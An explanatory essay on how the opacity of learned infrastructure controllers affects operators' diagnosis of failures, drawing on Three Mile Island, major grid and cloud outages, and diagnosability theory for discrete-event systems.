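# Opacity of learned infrastructure controllers and operators' ability to diagnose failures

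## Normal accidents, learned controllers and the time to diagnose

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory to explain why disasters happen in complex technology, after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that in some systems, several small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and faster than operators can work out what is happening. Better equipment and training help, but they cannot rule out such accidents. Perrow called them "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent.

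In 1979, the operators at Three Mile Island failed to work out in time what was happening in a plant made of valves, pumps and relays. Engineers have since begun to hand parts of the control of power grids, road traffic and communication networks to neural networks, which choose their actions by rules that no one wrote down. Operators who work with neural networks may find failures harder to diagnose, and one proposed remedy is to require explanations of what the neural networks do. Each step of this reasoning needs checking, starting with what went wrong at Three Mile Island.

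### Three Mile Island

In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure high enough to stop the water from boiling. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure rises too high. The *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Kemeny Commission, 1979) traces the valve's role in how a routine shutdown led to the ruin of the reactor.

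Shortly after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor coolant heated up, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds in, the reactor shut itself down, as designed. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drainage line.

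No instrument in the control room at Three Mile Island showed the valve's position. A light on the panel showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, which was the signal for it to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow 1981) recounts that the utility had added the light after the same valve failed once before, when operators had no easy way to tell whether it was open.

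The water level in the pressurizer misled them more seriously. Two minutes into the accident, emergency injection pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute to the system. The level in the pressurizer kept rising, so the operators concluded that the reactor had plenty of water. They had been trained to fear the system "going solid", or filling completely with water, which would leave no cushion of steam to control the pressure. Within minutes they cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. The coolant began to boil before the sixth minute. Steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level reading kept rising while the reactor emptied. The Kemeny Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the injection.

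Other signs pointed to a leak, but each had a harmless explanation. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve indicated that the valve was open, but a slight leak had kept the pipe close to that temperature for some time. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled readings of around 230°F and attributed them to leftover heat. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. Perrow suspects that the crew misread the display because the higher figure did not fit what they already believed. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water in the sump of the containment building. After 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, and the crew switched them off to protect them.

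More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes. The Kemeny Commission heard testimony that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The printer that logged the alarms fell an hour and a half behind. The panel showed the coolant's pressure and temperature, but the Commission observed that nothing on it indicated that the two readings together meant boiling. Two closed valves on the emergency feedwater lines made no significant difference to the outcome, but they further distracted the operators until someone noticed them at eight minutes. A maintenance tag hid the indicator light for one of the valves.

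How long the operators took to diagnose the leak depends on what counts as a diagnosis. They stopped it at 6:22 by closing a backup valve. Shortly before, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked by telephone whether that valve was shut. One operator, Edward Frederick, testified once that an incoming shift supervisor had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. The Kemeny Commission did not settle why they closed it. Their delay in refilling the reactor suggests that they had not understood much. If they had known that it had been losing coolant for two hours, they would have started refilling it at once, but they waited almost another hour. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was uncovered. The operators restored a high and steady injection of water at 8:26, and the core was probably not covered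 again until about 10:30.

That afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded inside the containment building. People in the control room heard a thud, and a chart recorded a pressure jump of 28 pounds per square inch. A supervisor examined the chart within a minute or two, but he and his colleagues blamed the reading on a faulty instrument. Nobody realised there had been an explosion until late the next day.

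### Complexity, coupling and the time budget

Five faults together wrecked the reactor: a pump trip, a stuck valve, a light wired to the valve's command signal, a gauge that misleads once water boils, and training that stressed the danger of too much water. No single one would have done so. Perrow named two properties of a system that make such combinations likely. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned or invisible ways. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that a disturbance in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the two are not independent, since tight coupling between many parts is one cause of unplanned interactions.

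Perrow illustrates coupling with the time steam generators take to boil dry after losing their water supply. He writes that those in this manufacturer's design could do so in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes for two designs by other firms. On the morning of the accident, they boiled dry in about a minute and 45 seconds.

One can put the whole problem as an inequality. Call the time between the first sign of trouble and the point after which no one can prevent the harm the time budget, *T*. Operators avert the harm by their own understanding only if

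*t*(detect) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(act) < *T*

where diagnosis means identifying which fault or interaction produces the behaviour they observe. At Three Mile Island the clock started at 4:00. By about 6:00 some of the metal tubes that hold the fuel had already burst, which puts *T* at roughly 120 minutes. The first alarm came within seconds, and closing the backup valve was a matter of moments once someone thought of it. Nearly the whole two hours was therefore available for diagnosis. The crew took 142 minutes to close the valve, and that is a lower bound on the diagnosis if they closed it in desperation.

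Budgets on a power grid or a road network vary far more widely. The values below are typical orders of magnitude.

| Situation | Time budget | What a person can do in it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade: lines and generators trip one after another | Seconds | Nothing useful; automatic protection acts alone |
| Line overload: a conductor carries too much current, heats up and sags | Minutes, often 10 to 30 | Find the cause, reroute power, change a generator's output |
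| Congestion: expected flows or traffic exceed what the network can carry | Hours | Compare plans, consult colleagues, test options in a simulator |

A controller that acts quickly can give operators more time to respond to a failure, or remove the need for them to act at all. But it can also make diagnosis take longer, because operators have to work out what the controller did as well as what the grid did.

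### What a learned controller is

Rule-based automation follows rules that engineers wrote. An overcurrent relay opens a breaker if the current on a line stays above a set value for a set time. A remedial action scheme works the same way on a larger scale, tripping lines, generators or loads when it detects set conditions on a grid, such as the loss of two particular lines. An engineer can find out why the relay acted by comparing its settings with the recorded current.

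Engineers usually build a learned controller by another route, called reinforcement learning. At each step the controller receives an observation *o*. On a grid this might be the flow on every line, the output of every generator and the position of every switch. A policy π turns the observation into an action, *a* = π(*o*), such as reconnecting a line at a substation so that power takes a different path. A simulator computes the consequences and returns a reward *r*, a number that engineers have defined in advance, for instance the negative of the operating cost with a heavy penalty for a blackout. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected value of

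*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In a neural network the parameters may run to hundreds of thousands or millions. After a great many simulated days of operation, the engineers usually freeze them and, if the results are good enough, connect the policy to real measurements.

People decide what the controller can observe, which actions it can take, what counts as success and how the simulated grid behaves, but they don't decide which switching action should follow from a given flow on a given line. That connection results only from all the parameters together, so there is no setting to look up. Some learned controllers instead imitate the recorded decisions of human operators, or feed a learned forecast into a conventional optimiser. The same is true of their trained parts.

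Deployment in 2025 and 2026 appears uneven across sectors, though public accounts are patchy because they depend on what companies and agencies choose to announce. Some learned controllers act directly on physical equipment. In 2018, Google gave control of the cooling in several data centres to a neural-network system, within limits that conventional controls enforce. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, controllers that researchers had trained in a traffic simulator began setting the variable speed limits in 2024, with fixed rules able to override them. Other systems only advise. Google's Green Light project proposes changes to traffic-signal timing, and the city's engineers decide whether to make them.

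Much of the rest is still confined to simulation, including most published work on using reinforcement learning to reroute power through high-voltage grids. A good deal of that work uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. Researchers have also tried most neural schemes for pacing internet traffic mainly on emulated links. Learned control has thus advanced least in the high-voltage grid, the network whose failure would do the most harm. As a result, nobody can yet compare the accident records of grids with and without learned controllers.

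### Three kinds of opacity

A controller is opaque to a person, as the term is used here, if that person cannot tell why it acted as it did with the information and time they have. A designer with a week and a simulator may be able to explain an action that a dispatcher with four minutes cannot.

Opacity covers three conditions that writers on explainable AI often treat as one. In the first, the operator cannot read the controller's rule at all. A dispatcher given a printout of every parameter in a neural network would learn nothing from it about the next action. People usually mean this condition when they call neural networks black boxes.

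In another, the person can read the rule but does not know the reasons for it. Everyone on shift can see that a relay trips at 1,200 amperes, but the engineer who chose that number retired years ago and nobody can say whether it still suits the grid. The operators at Three Mile Island were in a similar position with the pressurizer. They could read the instruction to keep its level within range. The reason for the instruction was that the level normally indicates how much water the whole system holds, which stops being true once the water boils elsewhere. An operator who had that reason in mind would have had grounds to doubt the gauge.

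Finally, a person may know both a rule and its purpose and still fail to foresee how the rule will affect the system. The relief valve had a simple rule, to open above one pressure and close below another. Nobody in the control room worked out how an open valve would affect the level gauge, or how the gauge would affect their own decision to cut the injection.

Perrow's theory is mostly about this unforeseen effect on the system. A neural network adds a separate problem, an unreadable rule, and making the network perfectly legible would not remove the unforeseen effect. Operators can also fail to diagnose faults in plants without any learned component, as happened at Three Mile Island. A fair comparison therefore requires estimating how much a learned controller adds to opacity that may already be considerable.

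### The argument for requiring explanations

The case for an explainability requirement has four premises, which people seldom set out separately.

1. An interaction that operators cannot diagnose in time is likelier to become a catastrophe.
2. Learned controllers make such interactions harder to diagnose than rule-based automation does.
3. Explanations can restore the diagnosis.
4. Explanations should therefore be required.

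The last is as much a conclusion as a premise, and it needs more support than the other three provide, because a requirement has drawbacks and other remedies might achieve the same result with fewer of them. But the other claims hardly matter if late diagnosis makes no difference to how accidents end. Three Mile Island can provide evidence about whether it does, but not about the other claims, because the plant had no learned controller.

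### Does late diagnosis make catastrophe likelier?

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection, as those at Three Mile Island later would. The Davis-Besse operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, compared with 142 at Three Mile Island, and no serious consequences followed. The comparison is weaker evidence for the premise than those times suggest, because Davis-Besse was running at 9 percent of its power and Three Mile Island at 97, which left Davis-Besse with far less heat to remove and a longer time budget. An engineer at the manufacturer later wrote, in a memorandum that the Kemeny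 Commission quotes, that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. If he was right, the low power may have done more to save the plant than the quick diagnosis did. The two cases fit the inequality, but they don't show how much each side of it contributed.

A group of American researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, gave the best-known reply to Perrow. They studied "high-reliability organisations", including aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, which had very few accidents even though they seemed complex and tightly coupled. The researchers credited habits such as constant preoccupation with failure, reluctance to accept simple interpretations, and willingness to let the people who know the technology best make decisions, even against the rulebook. If they are right, a well-run organisation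 can avoid normal accidents.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think that this reply misreads its own evidence. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers removed the coupling. The designers divided the airspace into sectors that hardly interact, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to notice and correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. In the terms of the inequality, both have a large *T*. They add that La Porte himself described these organisations as working with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which means that *t*(diagnose) was small too.

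On this reading, the high-reliability studies support the premise, though they count against Perrow's separate claim that accidents are inevitable. I-24's speed signs or a grid's switching policy could in principle run with the same kind of slack. The grid fits the argument less well than airspace does, because disturbances spread through a synchronised network almost at once and operators can't hold two regions ten miles apart as controllers can with aircraft. If safety comes from expert staff on shift who know the technology in detail, it also matters a good deal whether they can understand a learned controller at all.

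The complaint about measurement is more damaging to Perrow. He charted whole industries by complexity and coupling, and Leveson and colleagues found that the accident record does not match the chart. Nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft are both in the most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate. Manufacturing is in a safe corner, although it includes refineries and chemical plants, many of which have a poor record. The mismatch arises partly because plants within one industry differ in design, and partly because the chart leaves out the hazard. A bakery and a chemical works may be equally complex, but an accident at the chemical works could poison a town. Perrow also defined his two dimensions mostly by examples. He conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex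 an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

A related doubt is whether any evidence could count against the theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no number of years without a normal accident rules out a future one. Perrow did once count at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in nuclear energy before 1979 and predict about sixteen more in the following five years. That prediction could be checked, but the result would depend on the definition of a near accident.

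The premise about diagnosis survives these objections better than the theory it came from, because it doesn't depend on the chart. It depends on two durations, both expressed in minutes. Engineers can calculate how long a steam generator takes to boil dry or a conductor takes to sag, and trainers can use a simulator to measure how long a crew takes to find a fault. But nobody can measure beforehand how long it would take to diagnose an interaction that nobody has thought of, which is the kind Perrow worried about. Accident reports will also tend to make the link between slow diagnosis and disaster look stronger than it is, because investigators write much more about slow diagnoses that ended in disaster than about those after which nothing happened.

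Some critics place the cause of the accident entirely outside the control room. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) sets a rival explanation of major accidents against Perrow's technological one, and the official findings contain much evidence for an organisational account. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, the manufacturer's engineer who had studied Davis-Besse urged that all operators receive clear instructions to leave the injection running, but no instructions were sent. The Kemeny Commission blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, and thought that such deficiencies made an accident like this bound to happen eventually.

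Perrow gave the missing memorandum little weight. He noted that utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and that no operator could have remembered the right one without first knowing which kind of accident he was in. When the manufacturer did issue new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and it had to change them again. The two sides disagree about why the operators failed to understand their reactor, but neither disputes that they failed or that the core was lost as a result. That is enough to support the premise, although the disagreement matters to the remedy, because an explanation on a screen does little for a crew trained to worry about the wrong danger.

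The strongest objection concerns speed. In a cascade, detecting the problem and acting on it take longer than the time available, so even an instant and perfect diagnosis would come too late. In the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the grid collapsed less than a minute after the first large losses of generation. During that phase of an accident, the outcome depends on whether automatic protection holds, and neither operators' ability to diagnose the failure nor any explanation given to them makes a difference.

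The same distinction between fast and slow accidents arose in the nuclear industry. Designers and regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which leave no time for significant operator action. The Kemeny Commission suspected that this was why the control room was so poor. The room's design did not account for what operators would need in a small leak that developed over hours, when they could have made a difference.

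Before a cascade, there is often a slower period when a line runs hot or a voltage drifts, and someone who understood the cause could still act. Afterwards, operators have to restore the network and decide which equipment to trust, and they may still not know what happened. At Three Mile Island, the people managing the accident did not know for more than a day that their own chart had recorded a hydrogen explosion. Operators of a learned controller would have to decide whether to switch it back on, and they could not decide well without knowing whether it had caused the trouble.

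Even in the slower stretch, some protective steps work without a diagnosis, as leaving the injection pumps running would have done in 1979. Closing the backup valve may have been another such step. It stopped the leak, but the reactor was left half empty, and the operators did not know they had to refill it. The premise therefore holds as a statement about likelihood, and for situations where operators have minutes or hours to respond. Grid researchers are building learned controllers for such situations, to steer power around an overloaded line or to prevent congestion.

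## Whether rule-based automation is already opaque to its operators

Whether learned controllers make failures harder to diagnose depends on how well people understand the relays, scripts and control loops they already have. Four large outages between 2003 and 2025 give some idea of this. In all four, engineers had written down the automation's rules, yet the people in charge did not see what it was doing until the damage was done. In principle, people may be unable to read such a rule, not know the reason for it, or fail to foresee its effect on the rest of the system, and the four cases differ in which of these problems occurred.

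### How a remedial action scheme works

A remedial action scheme often disconnects healthy equipment to protect the grid as a whole, whereas an ordinary relay disconnects the equipment that has the fault. WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, describes how engineers design these schemes in its *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022). They simulate the grid and decide when to arm the scheme, which event triggers it, what it does and how quickly it must finish. The scheme may have less than a second to act if generators could fall out of step with one another, or several minutes if a line is overheating.

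Suppose two lines carry power out of a valley full of power stations, and each can carry 1,200 megawatts (MW). If one line fails, the other has to take the whole export *E*, so the scheme must trip at least

max(0, *E* − 1,200) MW

of generation. At an export of 1,000 MW it has nothing to do. At 2,000 MW, the loss of a line makes it trip 800 MW. A dispatcher could learn this rule in a minute.

The rule does not cover what happens outside the valley. The towns that were using those 800 MW now draw them from elsewhere, over other lines, and a scheme on one of those lines may be close to its own trigger. Twenty schemes make 190 pairs, and many more combinations if the order in which they act matters. A single scheme often has its sensors, logic and breakers at different sites, and several companies may own parts of it. Utilities keep adding schemes because they are usually cheaper and quicker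 to build than a new transmission line. WECC tells designers to look for harmful side effects and to coordinate each scheme with the others, and North American standards now require periodic reviews.

### The Southwest blackout of September 2011

On 8 September 2011, two such schemes helped to black out San Diego. The blackout began when a 500-kilovolt line bringing power from Arizona tripped. Within 11 minutes, about 2.7 million customers in California, Arizona and Mexico lost power. The same line had tripped in July without causing a cascade. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated the blackout jointly (FERC and NERC, 2012).

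With the Arizona line gone, San Diego drew more power from the north, over five lines that run past the San Onofre nuclear plant. Staff at the California grid operator could see that the flow had passed its limit of 2,500 MW. They believed they had 30 minutes to reduce it, and called on generators that needed 10 or 20 minutes to start. But a separation scheme at San Onofre would open all five lines in less than 30 minutes if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amperes, or about 3,100 MW. Nobody in any control room was monitoring the combined current. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have cut off about 240 MW of demand in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it that this was necessary.

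The scheme had never operated before. The regional coordinator, which monitors the whole western grid, had no alarm to warn that the scheme was about to act, and it treated changes in the status of remedial action schemes as lower-priority alarms. Its staff noticed the open breakers afterwards.

By then another scheme had made matters worse. The Imperial Irrigation District, a neighbouring utility, had specified this scheme to protect a transformer at its El Centro substation. When the flow towards El Centro passed 269 MW, the scheme tripped generators in Mexico that were helping to supply San Diego. About four seconds later, with the flow above 289 MW, it also opened the line to El Centro. The transformer was then carrying 38 percent of its normal rating, and its own protection would not have acted below 178 percent. The loss of the Mexican generators raised the current past San Onofre from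 about 8,400 to 9,500 amperes. FERC and NERC simulated the event with the El Centro scheme behaving differently.

| What the El Centro scheme does | Current past San Onofre | Do the five lines open? |
|---|---|---|
| Trips the generators, then opens the line (as happened) | 9,500 A, then 8,700 A | Yes |
| Opens the line only | About 7,730 A | Probably not |
| Trips the generators only | Above 8,000 A | Yes |
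| Does nothing | Above 8,000 A | Yes |

San Diego would probably have kept its power if the scheme had opened the line and left the generators running. Even someone who had memorized both sets of settings could not have predicted this without a model of the grid.

Both schemes did what they were set to do. The Imperial Irrigation District had wanted the El Centro scheme when the substation had only one transformer taking power from the 230-kilovolt line. It had since installed another, and FERC and NERC doubted that anyone still needed the scheme. At San Onofre, nobody had foreseen that both reactors would shut down seconds after the lines opened. The scheme's owner, Southern California Edison, had classed it as a "safety net" and believed that this excused the company from studying the consequences. The inquiry's simulations showed that the scheme could black out San Diego even if it operated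 by accident on a normal day, when demand was above 3,500 MW, as it was for 851 hours in 2010.

While trying to restore power after the blackout, Edison's staff and the plant's operators debated for half an hour about the conditions for resetting the scheme. The investigation took eight months, according to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*. FERC and NERC concluded that owners should regularly check each scheme against other schemes and protection systems, because it could cause unintended harm whether it operated correctly or in error.

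### Two race conditions

Software can follow its rules for years and then fail because two of its processes act in an unlucky order. Programmers call this a race condition. One contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Another caused Amazon's outage of October 2025.

Shortly after 2:14 p.m. on the day of the 2003 blackout, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working and gave no sign of failure. No new alarms appeared, so the operators assumed that all was well. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped. Staff at neighbouring companies phoned about the trouble, but the operators discounted their reports. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that its servers had failed. They restarted one at 3:08 and saw from the diagnostics that every program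 was running, but they did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming in again. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that the operators took more than 90 minutes to begin suspecting the alarm system.

Finding the error took about eight weeks. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how half a dozen people at GE Energy, which made the software, went through roughly a million lines of alarm code with the utility and outside consultants. They could reproduce the crash only by adding delays to slow the program down while feeding it alarms. Two processes had gained permission to write to the same data at the same moment, within a window of milliseconds, and the corrupted data had sent the alarm program into an endless loop. By GE's count, the software had run for more than three million hours without the error appearing. The company sent a patch to all its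 customers, more than 100 utilities worldwide.

The operators at FirstEnergy knew what alarms were for, but did not foresee that a failed alarm system would look the same as an afternoon with no alarms. The engineers' difficulty was closer to being unable to read the rules. Anyone who knows the programming language can read one line of such a program, but a million lines running at the same time are much harder to understand.

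Amazon's engineers reached a first diagnosis much faster. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Other machines find the database through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program, the Planner, regularly drew up a new plan of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to install the latest plan, so that the service could keep running if any one copy failed.

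Each Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in place. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor had unusually long delays. While it kept retrying, another installed a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, and with it every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in Northern Virginia. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair.

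The outage began at 11:48 p.m. and lasted more than 14 hours. Engineers had traced it to the DNS records by 12:38 a.m. and had restored them by 2:25, but the outage continued. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers now had so many of them to re-register that the attempts expired before they could finish. The engineers had no recovery procedure for this. They tried several remedies before 4:14, when they limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system. From 5:30 some customers' connections also failed because automatic health checks were removing healthy machines from service. This happened because the checking system had put new machines into service before their network settings arrived. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers switched off the automatic removals at 9:36.

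AWS had written all of these rules itself and employed people who knew what each was for, so neither scattered ownership nor forgotten reasons can explain the outage. Its engineers had not foreseen how the programs would affect one another. The figure of 50 minutes to the first diagnosis also slightly overstates how quickly they understood the failure. By then they knew that the DNS records were at fault, but not necessarily why, and the company's account does not give the time at which they discovered the race condition. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the error.

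### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

*28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to "many interacting factors" rather than a single program or scheme. The factors it identifies include oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected themselves.

Oscillations preceded the disturbance, with two episodes of instability about 30 and 10 minutes before it, according to a grid specialist quoted in the trade publication Digital Substation. S&P Global reports that the operators responded by arranging trades that reduced the flow from Spain to France, setting the direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed power, and coupling lines in southern Spain. These steps calmed the oscillations, but lower flows and extra lines also tend to raise the voltage, because a lightly loaded high-voltage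 line feeds reactive power into the grid. Reactive power is the part of the electrical flow that does no net work but holds voltage up. The voltage settled between 390 and 420 kilovolts and then rose again, though it stayed within the permitted range. The grid operators' calculations that morning showed that the system could still withstand the loss of any single element.

The cascade took about 90 seconds. Generators began to disconnect at 12:32. At 12:33:16, more than 700 MW of solar generation in the Badajoz region disconnected in one event, and nearly 1,000 MW followed across five provinces in the next two seconds. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led ENTSO-E's investigation, put the point of no return at 12:33:18 (ECO News, *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, 2026). The blackout was complete eleven seconds later.

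Many of the plants that tripped were following a simple rule to disconnect when the voltage got too high. Once enough had disconnected, the voltage rose further and more plants tripped. Other rules left the grid with little to stop this. Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power followed their output and did not respond to the voltage. Operators switched shunt reactors, which lower voltage, by hand. Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, as Meyer-Tien noted in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

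At least ten trips did not comply with the applicable requirements, and some relays responded to the voltage at a point away from the plant's grid connection. Solar installations below 1 MW also tripped in large numbers, and local network operators could not see their output in real time. To predict what would happen at 436 kilovolts, an operator in the national control room would have needed the settings of relays owned by many others.

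Even the scale that European operators use to classify incidents fitted the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal poorly. According to the chapter of ENTSO-E's final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent too high for 16 seconds, but the scale counts such a violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations didn't meet any of the scale's criteria either.

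ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes two of the panel's caveats. The clocks on the recording equipment did not agree closely enough to establish the exact order of events that happened within a very short time. The panel also could not find out why some of the generators tripped before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault records to give. The operators had mainly struggled with an effect they did not foresee, and scattered settings had made it harder to foresee. For these generators, the investigators lacked more basic information, because even if a relay's rule is perfectly clear, nobody can tell without a recording whether the relay acted, or on what measurement.

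### Opacity in practice and in principle

Rule-based automation is opaque in practice when different people own its settings, the reasons for those settings are forgotten, and nobody studies their effects until something goes wrong. The rules can be read, but the operator on shift may not have them at hand or be able to work out their consequences in time. A neural network might therefore seem to add little opacity.

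The way dispatchers work supports this view. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, describe operators who take cues from alarms and displays, match them to patterns from earlier events, and test the resulting explanation mentally or with software. They do not consult the logic of each device. If a scheme has never operated, like the one at San Onofre, operators have no earlier event to match.

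Software does not help if operators do not see its results. Forty-four minutes before the Arizona line tripped in 2011, a program at the Imperial Irrigation District predicted that losing one transformer at another substation would overload the second transformer there enough to trip it. The program did not sound an alarm, and the operator had not opened the page that showed the prediction. When the line tripped, relays disconnected both transformers in less than 40 seconds.

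The aftermath of these accidents supports the case for written rules. GE Energy could find a coding error and send a fix to a hundred utilities. AWS could identify the check that had gone stale. FERC and NERC could simulate the 2011 blackout without one action of one scheme, because they knew exactly what the scheme did and at what flow.

A neural controller is opaque in principle because it contains no readable rule. Engineers can test it in a simulator, but they will find nothing in it that corresponds to the stale check in the Enactor. They can retrain it, but must then make sure that it has not become worse elsewhere.

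The difference between rule-based and learned controllers is less sharp than this suggests. GE's team found the error partly by replaying alarms with altered timing until the program crashed, and engineers could study a neural network in much the same way. In Spain, the written rules were not enough for investigators where recordings were missing. A learned controller with every input logged might be easier to investigate than a thousand relays without such logs.

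Still, a written rule can give operators a threshold to watch before an accident, while a policy with a million parameters may have none. In 2011, the number 8,000 could have been displayed on a screen, with an alarm at 7,500 and an instruction to cut off demand. FERC and NERC thought it possible that procedures and training built around that number would have prevented the separation. The opacity of rule-based automation is therefore partly the result of neglect, which owners can remedy with studies, alarms and shared settings. It is unclear whether they will. FERC and NERC traced the 2011 blackout to poor planning and poor awareness of grid conditions, and noted that investigators had named both as causes of the blackout eight years earlier.

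Four notorious outages cannot show how often operators misunderstand their automation, because automation that works as expected does not prompt long investigation reports. They do show that the baseline for operators' understanding is low, and that the premise is too broad if it covers every stage of an accident. The operators in these cases were not reading rules in the first minutes, so unreadable rules might not have delayed them much more. The stronger case against learned controllers concerns the months before an accident, when engineers could turn a known threshold into an alarm, and the weeks after it, when they have to find and correct the error.

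The comparison also makes learned controllers and rule-based automation look more like alternatives than they are. A learned controller would work alongside the existing relays and separation schemes. If one had been rerouting power around San Diego in 2011, the separation scheme at San Onofre would still have been set to trigger at 8,000 amperes, with nobody monitoring it.

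## Diagnosability: whether the available signals can identify a fault at all

On the day of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators could not have found the software failure from their alarm screens, however carefully they read them. They needed another signal, such as the phone calls from neighbouring companies.

Control engineers call a fault diagnosable if an observer who knows how the system works and sees all its observable signals can always tell, within a bounded delay, that the fault has occurred. The definition assumes that this observer makes every deduction the signals allow. Diagnosability therefore distinguishes faults that operators could have found but missed from faults that nobody could have found with the instruments available.

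### The definition

*On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the concept of diagnosability to the early 1990s, when engineers at Ford and at Johnson Controls, which makes heating and ventilation equipment, wanted to diagnose faults in machines with few sensors. Meera Sampath and colleagues published the standard definition in 1995.

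A machine can be modelled as a discrete-event system, which has a finite number of states and moves from one to another when an event occurs. A run is a sequence of events. Some events are observable, such as a command or a change in a sensor reading. Others leave no direct record, including the fault *f*. The projection *P* deletes the unobservable events from a run and keeps the rest in order. If a valve opens, sticks and then receives a command to close, the projection of that run is "open, close". A run with the same observable events in which the valve never sticks has the same projection.

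The fault *f* is diagnosable if there is a number *n* such that, for every run *s* that ends in *f* and every continuation *t* of at least *n* events,

every possible run *w* with *P*(*w*) = *P*(*st*) contains *f*.

A fault is diagnosable if, once *n* more events have followed it, no fault-free run could have produced the same observations. This must hold for every continuation, so a single sequence of events that hides the fault forever violates the condition.

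The number *n* counts events, not minutes. A fault that becomes identifiable after six events is diagnosable even if those events take six weeks, which doesn't help a dispatcher who has ten minutes. The 1995 test does, however, require some bound on the number of events. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, includes a system with an error that fails this test because it can stay hidden for any number of steps, even though it always shows eventually.

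Recording the time of each event can make a fault diagnosable. In an example from *A State Class Construction for Computing the Intersection of Time Petri Nets* (2019), the faulty and healthy systems produce the same two events in the same order, so the fault can be detected only from the delay between them.

### Two controllers for one pump

The order in which a controller gives commands can determine whether a fault is diagnosable. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) demonstrates this with a pump, a valve that can stick, and a single sensor that shows whether anything is flowing. The controller must start the pump and open the valve when there is demand, and stop the pump and close the valve when there is none. It can give these commands in different orders, and the table shows the sensor reading after each command if the valve sticks open.

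| Order of commands | Healthy valve | Valve stuck open |
|---|---|---|
| Open valve, start pump, stop pump, close valve | No flow, flow, no flow, no flow | No flow, flow, no flow, no flow |
| Start pump, open valve, close valve, stop pump | No flow, flow, no flow, no flow | No flow, flow, **flow**, no flow |

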